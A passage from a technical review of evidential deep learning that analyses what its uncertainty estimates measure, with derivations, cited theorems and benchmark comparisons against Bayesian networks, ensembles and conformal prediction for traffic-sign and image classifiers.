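Each density must integrate to 1 over the whole latent space, so high density in one region requires low density elsewhere. An image that lands far from all the training images therefore receives almost no evidence. Training requires no unfamiliar images, but the method depends on the first part of the network placing unfamiliar images far from familiar ones.

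Even this evidence is not a count of nearby images. A density is an amount per unit of area or volume, so its value at a point depends on the scale of the latent space, which the network learns. Only the total evidence over the whole space is fixed. If the network maps 1,000 training images of one class evenly onto an area of 0.01, the density there is 100 and each image receives evidence of 100,000, a hundred times the number of training images in the class.

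*Deep evidential regression* applies the idea to numerical predictions, such as the distance to a pedestrian. It assumes that measurements scatter around an unknown mean with an unknown variance. According to Pandey and Yu, the second-order distribution in this case is a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. It has four parameters, so the network has four outputs: the predicted mean *γ*, the number of imaginary observations *ν* behind that mean, and two values *α* and *β* that describe the noise. If *α* is greater than 1, they give

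expected noise variance (aleatoric) = *β* ÷ (*α* − 1)

variance of the mean (epistemic) = *β* ÷ (*ν*(*α* − 1))

For a predicted distance of 40 metres with *ν* = 4, *α* = 3 and *β* = 8, the standard deviation is 2 metres for the noise and 1 metre for the mean. As in classification, the network itself outputs the number of "observations" behind the mean, here four.

### Images from which the network cannot learn

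Pandey and Yu traced the poor accuracy on CIFAR-100 to the function that produces the evidence. Training adjusts a network's weights using the *gradient*, which describes how fast and in which direction the loss changes as each weight changes. If a small change in the raw outputs does not affect the evidence, the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from that image.

Suppose the raw outputs for a sign reading 30 are −2 for "30", −1 for "50" and −3 for "80". ReLU turns all three into zero evidence, and the evidence stays at zero after any small change to the raw outputs. The labelled image therefore has no effect on training. With the same raw outputs, a softmax network would have a strong gradient towards "30", 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

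This is a serious defect because a network should output no evidence for images it does not recognise, which early in training can include many of the images it is supposed to learn. The penalty for wrong classes doesn't help, since it excludes the evidence for the correct class. Using the exponential function instead of ReLU leaves some gradient, but it still approaches zero as the evidence does. In the example, the evidence for "30" changes by only 0.14 for each unit of change in the raw output.

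The remedy that Pandey and Yu propose combines the exponential function with an additional term in the loss:

−*u* · log(evidence for the correct class)

Training treats *u* in this term as a constant. The term then pushes up the raw output for the correct class with strength *u*, which is 0.84 in the example. The push is strongest when the network has no evidence and weakens as evidence accumulates.

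*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) extends the remedy to a family of functions for producing evidence. It describes the problem more cautiously, as a "learning-freeze" in which gradients become extremely small. *UASPL* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the penalty for each image, weighting it by *u* if the answer is correct and 1 − *u* if it is wrong, so confident mistakes receive the heaviest penalty.

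The prior weight also causes difficulty because it grows with the number of classes. With 100 classes, the network needs evidence of 1,880 to give the correct class a probability of 0.95, compared with 37 for three classes. One variant, R-EDL, therefore makes the prior weight adjustable. Tang and colleagues defend the original choice by proving that adding exactly 1 per class minimises an upper bound on the error for new data. But the setting with the lowest bound may not have the lowest error, so adjusting the weight could still help.

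### Deriving the loss from Bayesian inference

The original loss combines parts that each seem reasonable, but Sensoy and colleagues did not derive it from a single statistical model. Three groups published such derivations in 2026. All three use *variational inference*, which replaces a probability distribution that is too hard to compute with the closest member of a simpler family. An older, related method, *belief matching*, also trains the network's Dirichlet distribution to approximate a Bayesian posterior. Its loss rewards fitting the label and penalises distance from the prior. Unlike the original penalty, this one includes evidence for the correct class, so the evidence can no longer grow without limit.

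Tang and colleagues use this loss and also restrict the evidence through the network's design. For each class, the network learns a reference direction in its internal representation. The evidence for that class depends only on the angle between this direction and the image's representation, so larger internal values no longer produce more evidence.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, interpret the evidence as a count of imaginary observations that the network adds to the prior for each input. In ordinary Bayesian updating a label adds one observation, but in their generalised form a *temperature* determines how many it adds. This lets them describe earlier variants as changes to parts of one framework. For example, R-EDL changes the weight of the prior, and Pandey and Yu's additional term makes some labels count for more.

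Carlotti and colleagues show that if a network fits every training label perfectly, the evidence for each training image equals the temperature, which is 1 divided by the weight of the penalty. With three classes and a penalty weight of 1, each training image has evidence of 1 and a *u* of 0.75. With a weight of 0.01, the evidence is 100 and *u* is 0.03. The number of training images doesn't affect these values. The derivation gives the loss a clearer meaning, but it also shows that developers set *u* for familiar images when they choose the weight.

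### Evidence from the density of training data

To avoid this, Carlotti and colleagues make the amount of evidence depend on how much training data lies near the input:

*eₖ* = (number of training images) × (density of all training images at the input) × (probability of class *k*)

This method takes the class probability from an ordinary classifier and the density from a separate model. It needs only one density, and developers can train the two parts independently, whereas a posterior network learns a density for each class together with the classifier. For CIFAR-10, the density model used 640 values from the classifier's last internal layer. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for a posterior network.

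They also removed one part of the formula at a time. Removing the density lowered the AUROC to 0.50, so the uncertainty no longer distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Removing the number of training images didn't change the AUROC, because multiplying all the evidence by the same number doesn't change the ranking. The AUROC therefore can't show whether evidence of 50 should have been 5 or 500.

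The number does affect the probabilities. When Carlotti and colleagues left it out, the network classified CIFAR-10 equally well, but its probabilities became nearly uniform even for familiar images. When they included it, the probabilities became much more accurate for familiar images but more overconfident for unfamiliar ones. As with posterior networks, the amount of evidence depends on the units used to measure the density.

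### Softmax as a special case

In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) simplify the method. The original loss averages the error over the whole Dirichlet distribution, whereas their *plug-in* loss uses only the error at the distribution's mean. For squared error, this leaves out the variance term. They prove that the difference between the two losses shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ *S*, so it hardly matters when there is plenty of evidence.

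An ordinary softmax classifier fits into this framework. Its evidence is the exponential of each raw output, without the added 1. Its usual loss depends only on the mean, so training with it leaves the total evidence undetermined.

Hayta and colleagues tested the consequences on recordings of 30 spoken words. They withheld each network's most uncertain answers, setting the threshold so that 99.9% of the remaining answers were correct. The table shows the percentage of all recordings that the network answered correctly after this step, averaged over five runs. The two columns use different measures of uncertainty, entropy and vacuity.

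| Training | Entropy | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| Softmax with penalty | 84.5% | 80.4% |
| Evidential (logarithmic loss) with penalty | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Evidential (logarithmic loss) without penalty | 75.6% | 47.1% |

Without the penalty for evidence on wrong classes, withholding answers with high vacuity still made the remaining answers more accurate, but for the softmax and evidential networks in the table, vacuity worked much less well than entropy. Adding the penalty removed most or all of this difference. A network with the plug-in version of the logarithmic loss and no penalty reached about 84% with either measure, so the penalty was not always necessary. Averaging over the Dirichlet distribution was not enough by itself, since the evidential network without the penalty did worse than plain softmax. For the evidential network with the penalty, vacuity and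 entropy gave the same result, so vacuity added nothing beyond what the probabilities provided. An ordinary softmax network with entropy gave the best result, but all the recordings contained words from the training vocabulary, and vacuity is meant mainly for inputs outside it.

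## What the uncertainty of an evidential network measures

When an opinion comes from test counts, its uncertainty *u* falls as tests accumulate. An evidential network's *u* does not fall in the same way as training images accumulate, at least with several of the most common losses. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with these losses, the evidence for familiar images approaches a value that developers fix before training, and further training images do not raise that value. The evidence therefore does not stand for observations. If it did, a network trained on a million traffic signs would output more evidence for an ordinary sign than one trained on a thousand.

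### The best attainable output

The proof identifies the output with the smallest possible loss, assuming unlimited training data, a network that can represent any function, and training that always finds the minimum. Belief matching and posterior networks use essentially the same loss. For an image *x* whose correct class is *y*, it is

average of −log *π*(*y*) + *λ* · KL(*D*, flat)

*D* is the network's Dirichlet distribution for the image, *π* is a set of class probabilities drawn from it, and the average is over these draws. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and *λ* is the weight developers give it.

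Images that look alike can have different labels. Let *p*(*k*|*x*) be the share of images like *x* that belong to class *k*. Averaging the loss over these labels, dividing it by *λ* and writing *ν* for 1 ÷ *λ* gives

average of [log *D*(*π*) − sum over *k* of *ν* · *p*(*k*|*x*) · log *π*(*k*)] + a constant

The flat distribution contributes only to the constant, because its density is the same everywhere. The sum over *k* is the logarithm of a product of powers of the class probabilities. Apart from a constant factor, this product is the density of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + *ν* · *p*(*k*|*x*). The whole expression is therefore the divergence between *D* and that distribution, plus a constant. A divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best output is

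*αₖ* = 1 + *ν* · *p*(*k*|*x*)

The shares *p*(*k*|*x*) add up to 1, so the total evidence is *ν*. With *K* classes,

*u* = *K* ÷ (*K* + *ν*)

Neither result depends on the number of training images. With ten classes and a weight of 0.1, *ν* is 10 and *u* is 0.5 for every familiar input. A clean sign receives evidence of 10 for its class. A dirty sign that is equally likely to be a 30 or an 80 receives 5 for each, so its *u* is also 0.5. Carlotti and colleagues found the same total for a network that fits every training label perfectly, so the total evidence is *ν* both when a network memorises a small data set and when it learns from unlimited data.

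The table applies the formula to a clean image with ten possible classes. The last column gives the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the average entropy of class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. It ranges from 0 to 2.30, and the correct value here is 0 because the class is certain.

| Weight *λ* | Total evidence | *u* | Probability of the correct class | Measured aleatoric uncertainty |
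|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

Both kinds of uncertainty depend on the weight *λ*, even when the image and the data stay the same. Shen and colleagues observed this in practice. They trained evidential networks on samples of different sizes and measured epistemic uncertainty by *mutual information*, the entropy of the average class probabilities minus the average entropy. Accuracy rose with sample size, but the measured epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The measured aleatoric uncertainty varied with *λ*.

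### Which losses the result covers

The formula applies to belief matching, to posterior networks and to the prior networks that Malinin and Gales proposed in 2019. Their 2018 version reverses the order of the two distributions in the divergence, which leads to a different optimum. If an image could belong to either of two classes, the 2018 loss fits a single Dirichlet distribution to two narrow ones in different places, which spreads it out. Shen and colleagues also prove a general form of the result for other priors and for numerical predictions, which covers two regression methods but not deep evidential regression.

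The original loss of Sensoy and colleagues is a less clear case. Shen and colleagues include its squared error in their general result, but they give no simple formula for the optimum and assume a penalty on the evidence for all classes. As Liu and colleagues point out, the original penalty excludes the evidence for the correct class, so the loss has no finite optimum for a clean image. The amount of evidence the network outputs then depends on how long it is trained and how large its outputs can become, so this evidence is no closer to a count of observations.

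A 2023 variant that uses Fisher information, a measure of how sharply data determine a distribution's parameters, also falls outside the proof, but a simpler argument applies to most of these methods. Training minimises the average of the losses for single images. More images make this average more precise, but they do not change which output minimises it in the long run. Unless developers build the size of the data set into the loss or the network, the best output cannot depend on that size.

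Viktor Bengs and two co-authors had already objected in 2022 that the uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. Shen and colleagues found an error in two of the 2022 proofs, which take the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to be 0 instead of minus infinity. One of the theorems therefore fails, but the main objection still holds in a stronger form, because the uncertainty remains for every positive weight, not just large ones.

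### Why labels cannot teach the right amount of evidence

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) concluded that there seems to be no loss that rewards a network for correctly reporting its uncertainty as a second-order distribution. Such losses do exist for ordinary probabilities, and statisticians call them *proper scoring rules*. For example, someone who believes that rain has a probability of 0.7 minimises the expected squared error by reporting 0.7.

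The difficulty is easy to see with the fair coin and the planet that might have life. Beta(501, 501) could represent someone's belief about the coin and Beta(1, 1) their belief about the planet. Suppose a loss compares the reported distribution with the outcome, yes or no. The expected loss is

loss if yes × mean probability of yes + loss if no × mean probability of no

The mean probability is 0.5 in both cases, so any given report has the same expected loss for the coin as for the planet. Therefore, no loss function can make Beta(501, 501) the single best report for the coin and Beta(1, 1) the single best report for the planet.

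Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that for two broad groups of losses an honest report cannot even tie for the lowest expected loss. This is too strong for the first group, which includes the squared error at the mean of the reported distribution, because an honest report does minimise that loss. But every other report with the same mean also minimises it, so the loss still gives no reason to report the spread correctly.

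Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Learning a distribution over probabilities would require observing probabilities, but a label records only an outcome. They therefore suggest that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior. Shen and colleagues reply that the result is limited in scope, because developers can also train a network to match a second-order distribution that they have obtained another way.

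Deep evidential regression has a similar problem. In the earlier example of a pedestrian at 40 metres, the network output four imaginary observations, *α* = 3 and *β* = 8. The variance of the noise was 4 and the variance of the mean was 1. If the network instead outputs one imaginary observation and *β* = 5, with *α* unchanged, both variances are 2.5. The total is 5 in each case, and the two outputs predict the same distribution of measured distances. Apart from the penalty, the loss is therefore the same for any measurement.

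The penalty multiplies the prediction error by *α* plus twice the number of imaginary observations. It settles the tie in favour of fewer observations, however much data the network has seen. According to Shen and colleagues, Nis Meinert and two colleagues showed in 2023 that the optimum of this loss is a degenerate distribution, so the method's practical success probably depends on training stopping before it reaches that optimum.

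### Comparison with retraining on fresh data

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard for the second-order distribution, called the *reference distribution*. This is the distribution of predictions for one input that we would get by drawing many new training sets of the same size and training an ordinary network on each. It is wide if the prediction depends heavily on which examples happened to be in the training set.

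Jürgens and colleagues used simulated data because developers cannot normally draw fresh training sets. Each input was a single number between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of a positive label followed a curve from 0.5 up to 0.9. They generated training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. To estimate the reference distribution, they trained a small network on each of 100 fresh training sets. They then trained evidential versions of the same network, which output a Beta distribution.

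Without a penalty, the network that minimised the average loss over the Beta distribution predicted a distribution with almost no spread, even when trained on few examples. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 widened the distribution, which still differed substantially from the reference distribution, especially for inputs between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data. Other weights from 0.001 to 0.5 did not bring it noticeably closer to the reference.

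The formula from Shen and colleagues explains part of this mismatch. With a weight of 0.01, the total evidence is 100 at every familiar input. Where the true probability is 0.7, the best Beta distribution has a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.78, whether the network has 100 training examples or 1,000. The spread from retraining would normally be smaller by a factor of about three with the larger sample.

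In a second experiment, Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights. When the loss was an average over the Beta distribution, without a penalty, the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. When the loss used only the distribution's mean, the amount of evidence varied greatly from run to run. This is expected, since Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) have the same mean and therefore the same loss. Adding a penalty reduced both problems.

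The theorem about penalties is fairly weak because it guarantees a mismatch only for some weight and some input, so a well-chosen weight might still avoid one. This is unlikely under the later formula, because a single weight gives every familiar input the same total evidence, while the reference distribution is wider where examples are scarce.

The reference distribution can also miss errors. If every training set contains the same labelling mistake, all the retrained networks will agree on the wrong answer. Jürgens and colleagues therefore describe the distribution as what one might expect from a compatible method, not as the true epistemic uncertainty.

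### Why the ranking can still be useful

Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only that *u* be higher for them than for familiar ones. If familiar images have a *u* of about 0.5 and unfamiliar ones about 0.8, a threshold between the two values works. It would work equally well if the values were 0.001 and 0.01. The formula determines the evidence for familiar images but not for unfamiliar ones, for which a network may well output less evidence.

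Shen and colleagues compare evidential networks with an older kind of detector that uses an *energy*, computed from a classifier's logits:

energy = −log(sum of exp(logit) over all classes)

Softmax gives the same scores for logits of 3 and 1 as for logits of 103 and 101, but the energies are about −3 and −103, so the energy keeps information that softmax discards. Developers of these detectors train the classifier to give familiar images low energy and a set of unfamiliar images high energy. Evidential training has nearly the same effect because it raises the total evidence towards *ν* for familiar images. Prior networks also lower the total evidence towards zero for the unfamiliar images in their training data.

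Two experiments support this interpretation. Shen and colleagues replaced the evidential loss with a simple squared error between the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters and fixed targets, and the networks detected unfamiliar images about as well as before. They also lowered *λ* from 0.1 to 0.0001 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and smaller values always improved detection. Detection therefore works best at the setting that produces the most evidence, regardless of how much the network has learned.

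With a weight of 0.0001 and mutual information as the score, belief matching reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on four sets of unfamiliar images. In the same study, a version of the original evidential method reached 0.93. It scored 0.96 when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, compared with 0.75 in Carlotti and colleagues' tests. The weight may explain part of this difference, but the network architectures also differed.

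Evidential networks do not always rank unfamiliar inputs as more uncertain than familiar ones. On a simple problem with three clusters of points, belief matching failed to distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them. A posterior network with a two-dimensional latent space correctly gave empty regions high uncertainty, but it placed unfamiliar images in the same regions as familiar ones. A later version with one density for all classes averaged an AUROC of 0.20 on CIFAR-10 when the score was mutual information, so it usually rated unfamiliar images as less uncertain than familiar ones. The average was 0.63 when the score was the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution.

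The formula also gives all familiar images the same *u* at the optimum, including those that are hard to classify. If *u* still separates right answers from wrong ones on familiar data, either the network has not reached this optimum or its loss has a different one.

### Comparing evidence with real counts

There is no obvious way to count the training photographs that support the classification of a new one, but text allows a more direct test. In *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, Wang (2026) trained small language models to predict the next character in *Moby-Dick* from the previous eight. The training text had about a million characters, and Wang could count exactly how often each eight-character sequence occurred in it.

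The models had one output for the probabilities of the next character and another for the total evidence. Some models had only standard evidential training. Others learned the probabilities with the usual loss of a softmax classifier and the total evidence from the true counts. Wang withheld the counts for 20% of the sequences and used those sequences for testing. The first row of the table is the rank correlation between evidence and count after removing the effect of the model's confidence in its prediction. The second row uses pairs of sequences with the same predicted character and nearly the same confidence, one seen at most twice and the other at least 20 times. For the third row, the model had to distinguish between sequences in a later part of the book that occurred in the training text and those that did not.

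| Test | Standard evidential training | Softmax loss plus counts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true count | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| More evidence for the frequent sequence | 53% | 82% |
| AUROC for unseen sequences | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Standard training produced evidence essentially unrelated to the counts, as expected from the theorem. The models that combined the softmax loss with the counts did considerably better, even for sequences whose counts Wang had withheld. Adding the counts to standard evidential training helped much less, and the correlation was only 0.022. In a single run, giving the counts far more weight raised the correlation to 0.133, but prediction accuracy fell from 43% to 34%.

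Even in the models with the softmax loss, the evidence was a poor estimate of the count. Its typical error on the withheld sequences was a factor of about 1.8, compared with about 1.4 for predicting a constant. This comparison favours the constant because most sequences are rare. For sequences seen at least 20 times, the error was a factor of 2.6, compared with 5 for the constant.

Wang also examined whether the evidence could help decide which predictions to accept. Wang accepted predictions in order from least to most uncertain and averaged the error rate of the accepted predictions over all stages. Ordering by entropy gave an average of 0.28, and ordering by vacuity gave 0.515. The model's overall error rate was 0.517, so ordering by vacuity was hardly better than a random order. More than half of the errors occurred on sequences that the model had seen in training, often because several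 next characters were plausible. Even an accurate count of training examples would therefore not fully indicate whether an answer is correct.

The study used one novel and a very small model. Its correlation and pair tests covered only sequences that occurred at least twice and usually led to the same next character. It is still the most direct evidence here, because the true counts were available for comparison.

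### Attempts to restore the meaning of the evidence

The simplest remedy, reducing *λ* as the training set grows, would also lower *u* for familiar images that resemble only a handful of training images, such as a sign in fog. With a weight of 1 ÷ *N* for *N* training images, every familiar image would receive total evidence of *N*, and *u* would approach zero.

Shen and colleagues propose *bootstrap distillation*. They draw 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training data, and train an ordinary network on each. They then train a single network to output a Dirichlet distribution that matches the spread of the 100 predictions for each training image. In their experiments, this network's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the data set grew. Its average detection AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.95, compared with 0.94 for belief matching, and the advantage was larger on CIFAR-100.

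This is the most direct answer to the theorem, because the target now depends on the data. It also supplies a set of probabilities to learn from, which Bengs and colleagues found missing from the labels. The amount of evidence may still be wrong. For a simple average, the variance between subsets containing 80% of the data is only a quarter of the variance between fresh data sets of the original size, which would make the evidence about four times too large. Drawing samples of the full size with replacement, as in the standard bootstrap, would avoid this error. Networks also differ because of their random starting weights, so the overall error is hard to predict. Unfamiliar images have no target, so the distilled network has to extrapolate.

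Carlotti and colleagues instead calculate the evidence from the number of training images and their density around the input. They prove that the Dirichlet distribution concentrates on the true class probabilities as the data set grows, provided that the density and class probability estimates both become accurate. Their method removes the dependence on *λ* and lets *u* approach zero where data are plentiful.

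The value of the evidence still depends on the units of the density, so it is not a count. In the 640 dimensions of the CIFAR-10 model, doubling the scale of every dimension would divide the evidence by 2⁶⁴⁰, a number with 193 digits. The proof shows that the evidence eventually becomes large enough, but not that its value is right for a particular data set.

The theorem is mostly accepted in the Bayesian derivations from 2026. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. They interpret *u* as *distributional uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about an input's class probabilities when the trained network is treated as fixed. The method does not measure uncertainty about the network itself.

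In Liu and colleagues' experiments, *u* closely followed two other measures of distributional uncertainty, mutual information and variance. They also show mathematically that all three are roughly proportional to 1 ÷ *S* when there is plenty of evidence. Because all three come from the same Dirichlet distribution, their agreement does not independently confirm that the distribution's width is right. Epistemic uncertainty from an ensemble behaved differently when they corrupted the images. Their derivation clarifies what the method computes, but a safety case also needs to account for the possibility that the network has learned the wrong class probabilities.

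### Evidence in a safety case

A network with ten classes and a weight of 0.0001 outputs evidence of 10,000 for a familiar sign. If developers entered this in a safety case as a count, one photograph would count about 20 times as much as all 480 construction signs in Herd and Burton's test. Training the same network with a weight of 0.1 would reduce the evidence to 10.

The error can also change a decision. Suppose one camera's network uses a weight of 0.0001 and classifies a sign as 30, while a second camera's network uses 0.1 and classifies it as 80. Cumulative fusion adds evidence of 10,000 for "30" to evidence of 10 for "80", giving "30" a probability of 0.998. If the developers had swapped the two weights, "80" would have a probability of 0.998 instead, so the result depends on the weights rather than on which camera is more reliable.

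Developers can still use the score to rank outputs if they test the ranking on the kind of inputs they need it for. A score that works on house numbers may miss a damaged road sign, and one that detects unfamiliar images may miss mistakes on familiar ones. A threshold is specific to one trained network. With ten classes, a limit of *u* = 0.1 accepts every familiar image when the weight is 0.01 and rejects every one when the weight is 0.1. After retraining the network, developers therefore have to choose the threshold again and repeat the test before relying on it.

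## Comparison with Bayesian neural networks and ensembles

Bayesian neural networks and ensembles represent uncertainty about a network's weights, which an evidential network does not. They produce many networks that fit the training data and compare their answers for the same image. If the answers agree, it hardly matters which network the car uses, but if they differ, the training data don't determine the answer.

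### Where the spread of predictions comes from

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Developers choose a prior distribution for the weights *θ*, and the training data turn it into a posterior distribution, which favours weights that explain the labels well. The probability of class *k* for an image *x* is then

*p*(*k*|*x*) = average of *p*(*k*|*x*, *θ*) over weights *θ* drawn from the posterior

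Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for millions of weights. A common approximation gives each weight its own normal distribution and ignores the dependence between weights. To classify an image, the program draws a complete set of weights, runs the network, and repeats this many times.

*Monte Carlo dropout* is easier to add to an existing network. During training, dropout randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero on each pass, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Programmers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, each pass gives a slightly different answer for the same input. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued in 2016 that these answers approximate samples from a Bayesian posterior.

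For a *deep ensemble*, developers train the same network several times, each time with different random starting weights and a different order of training images, and average the answers. The study *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of estimating uncertainty, using ten networks for the ensemble and 100 passes per image for dropout and for the Bayesian network.

### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

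Entropy splits the uncertainty of such a collection in the same way as it does for a Dirichlet distribution:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + mutual information

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty, the average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information is the epistemic part. The mutual information equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the members' predictions from their mean, so it is zero when all members agree.

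The table gives invented predictions from five ensemble members for signs that can only read 30 or 80.

| Image | Probability of "30" from each member | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 30 sign | 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.097 | 0.001 |
| Dirty sign | 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.691 | 0.002 |
| Unfamiliar typeface | 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.348 | 0.345 |

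The ensemble's average prediction is the same for the last two signs. Its members all give similar, uncertain predictions for the dirty sign, but conflicting predictions for the sign in an unfamiliar typeface. More training pictures in that typeface would probably resolve the conflict, but the dirty sign would still be ambiguous.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how good the ensemble members are. A person might read the unfamiliar typeface easily. If so, the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero, and the 0.348 in the table is also epistemic.

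Developers can translate the spread into an opinion by choosing the Beta distribution with the same mean and variance. For the dirty sign, this gives *α* + *β* = 249, so with a prior weight of *W* = 2 the uncertainty *u* is 0.008, as if someone had observed 247 trials. For the unfamiliar typeface, the sum is only 0.72. No opinion matches a sum below the prior weight, which arises here because the members' predictions are more spread out than a flat distribution. Like an evidential network's evidence, the 247 trials are imaginary, since the number comes from the predictions of five networks trained on the same data.

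### Credal sets and conformal prediction

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that are not ranked by how likely they are. The *credal wrapper* method builds one from an ensemble by taking the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. In the example, the probability of "30" lies between 0.45 and 0.55 for the dirty sign and between 0.05 and 0.95 for the unfamiliar typeface. The set is meant to contain the true class probabilities, but it does so only if the members differ enough for each true probability to fall between the lowest and highest values.

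Hofman and colleagues tested whether the sets of predicted probabilities contain the true ones, using images that several people had labelled and treating the share of votes for each class as its true probability. For microscope images of mouse bone with three classes, the sets from three methods contained the vote shares for only 2% to 5% of the images. On a small collection of MRI scans, the figure was 23% to 27% for two methods and 83% for the third, but the third method's probability ranges had an average width of 0.67, compared with 0.13 for the others. The test is strict, because the set has to match the shares to within 0.005 and about 15 votes per bone image give only a rough estimate of a probability. Even so, nobody should read the lower end of such a range as a guaranteed minimum.

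*Conformal prediction* outputs a set of labels, such as "30 or 80". According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), it works with any trained network and guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%.

Developers compute how badly the correct label fits each of a set of labelled calibration images that the network has not seen, for example as 1 minus the label's softmax score. With 999 images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th smallest of these values. For a new image, the prediction set includes every label whose value is at or below the threshold. The guarantee assumes that the new image and the calibration images are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The value for the new image's correct label is then equally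 likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900.

This probability is an average over many possible calibration sets. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that it does not describe the one predictor that developers have calibrated, and they propose a guarantee that does. The difference matters when calibration data are scarce. With a target of 90%, the predictor's coverage falls between about 83% and 95% for 95% of calibration sets of 99 images.

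The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so good coverage in daylight can hide poor coverage on rainy nights. On the mouse-bone images, four versions of conformal prediction reached the 90% target on average, but the labels in the set accounted for at least 90% of the votes on only 74% to 79% of individual images. Changed conditions violate exchangeability, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that coverage may then fail.

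Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023) tested conformal prediction on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and concluded that it fails to deliver the guarantees that safety-critical uses require. A prediction set can also contain the right answer without being useful. If the set for a speed-limit sign contains both 30 and 80, the car still has to choose a speed.

### Differences from evidential networks

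The table summarises the main practical differences, with the numbers of passes from Hofman and colleagues' benchmark.

| Method | Passes per image | Unfamiliar images in training | Developers' main choices | Meaning of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 1 | most prior networks only | penalty weight, prior weight | a ranking of inputs |
| Bayesian network | 100 | no | prior over the weights, approximation | a posterior probability, if both choices are sound |
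| Dropout | 100 | no | share of values switched off | a rough version of the same |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | no | number of members, starting weights | disagreement between members |
| Credal wrapper | 10 | no | as for the ensemble | range of the members' predictions |
| Conformal prediction | 1 | no, but labelled calibration data | target coverage, measure of fit | average coverage for exchangeable data |

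The evidential network's clearest advantage is that it needs little computation. If one pass takes 5 milliseconds, 100 passes in succession take half a second, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 18 metres. Running the passes in parallel shortens the delay but requires more hardware. An ensemble also multiplies the computation for training and the memory for the weights. Aravantinos and Schlicht mention a method that avoids repeated passes by calculating how dropout noise spreads through the network.

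All these methods except conformal prediction depend on a prior or something like one. An engineer may have a defensible belief about a failure rate, but is unlikely to have one about any of the 25 million weights in a network. For ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues centred the Bayesian network's prior on the weights of a network already trained on ImageNet, so the posterior uses the same photographs twice. A deep ensemble has no explicit prior, but its starting weights have a similar influence. On ImageNet, all ten members started from the same trained weights, so they differed only because of the randomness of further training.

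Mutual information therefore has no fixed relation to a failure rate. Aravantinos and Schlicht compare drawing sample networks with repeating a statistical experiment. Repeating an experiment produces new observations of the world, whereas the sampled answers all come from the networks whose reliability is in question. An ensemble can at least respond to more data, because its members can come to agree. With common evidential losses, developers instead fix the evidence for familiar images in advance. However, an ensemble's members share one training set, so their spread omits the variation that training on fresh data would cause.

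### Benchmark results

Hofman and colleagues used two measures to test how well each method's uncertainty ranks inputs. The first, for wrong answers on familiar images, is the accuracy of the answers that remain after the most uncertain are rejected, averaged over rejection rates from none to nearly all. The second is the AUROC for telling familiar images from very different ones, such as photographs of textures. They used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over three runs.

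| Method | ImageNet, accuracy with rejection | ImageNet, AUROC | CIFAR-10, accuracy with rejection | CIFAR-10, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.912 |
| Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.835 |
| Dropout | 0.921 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.894 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.952 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.987 | 0.890 |
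| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.564 | 0.989 | 0.887 |

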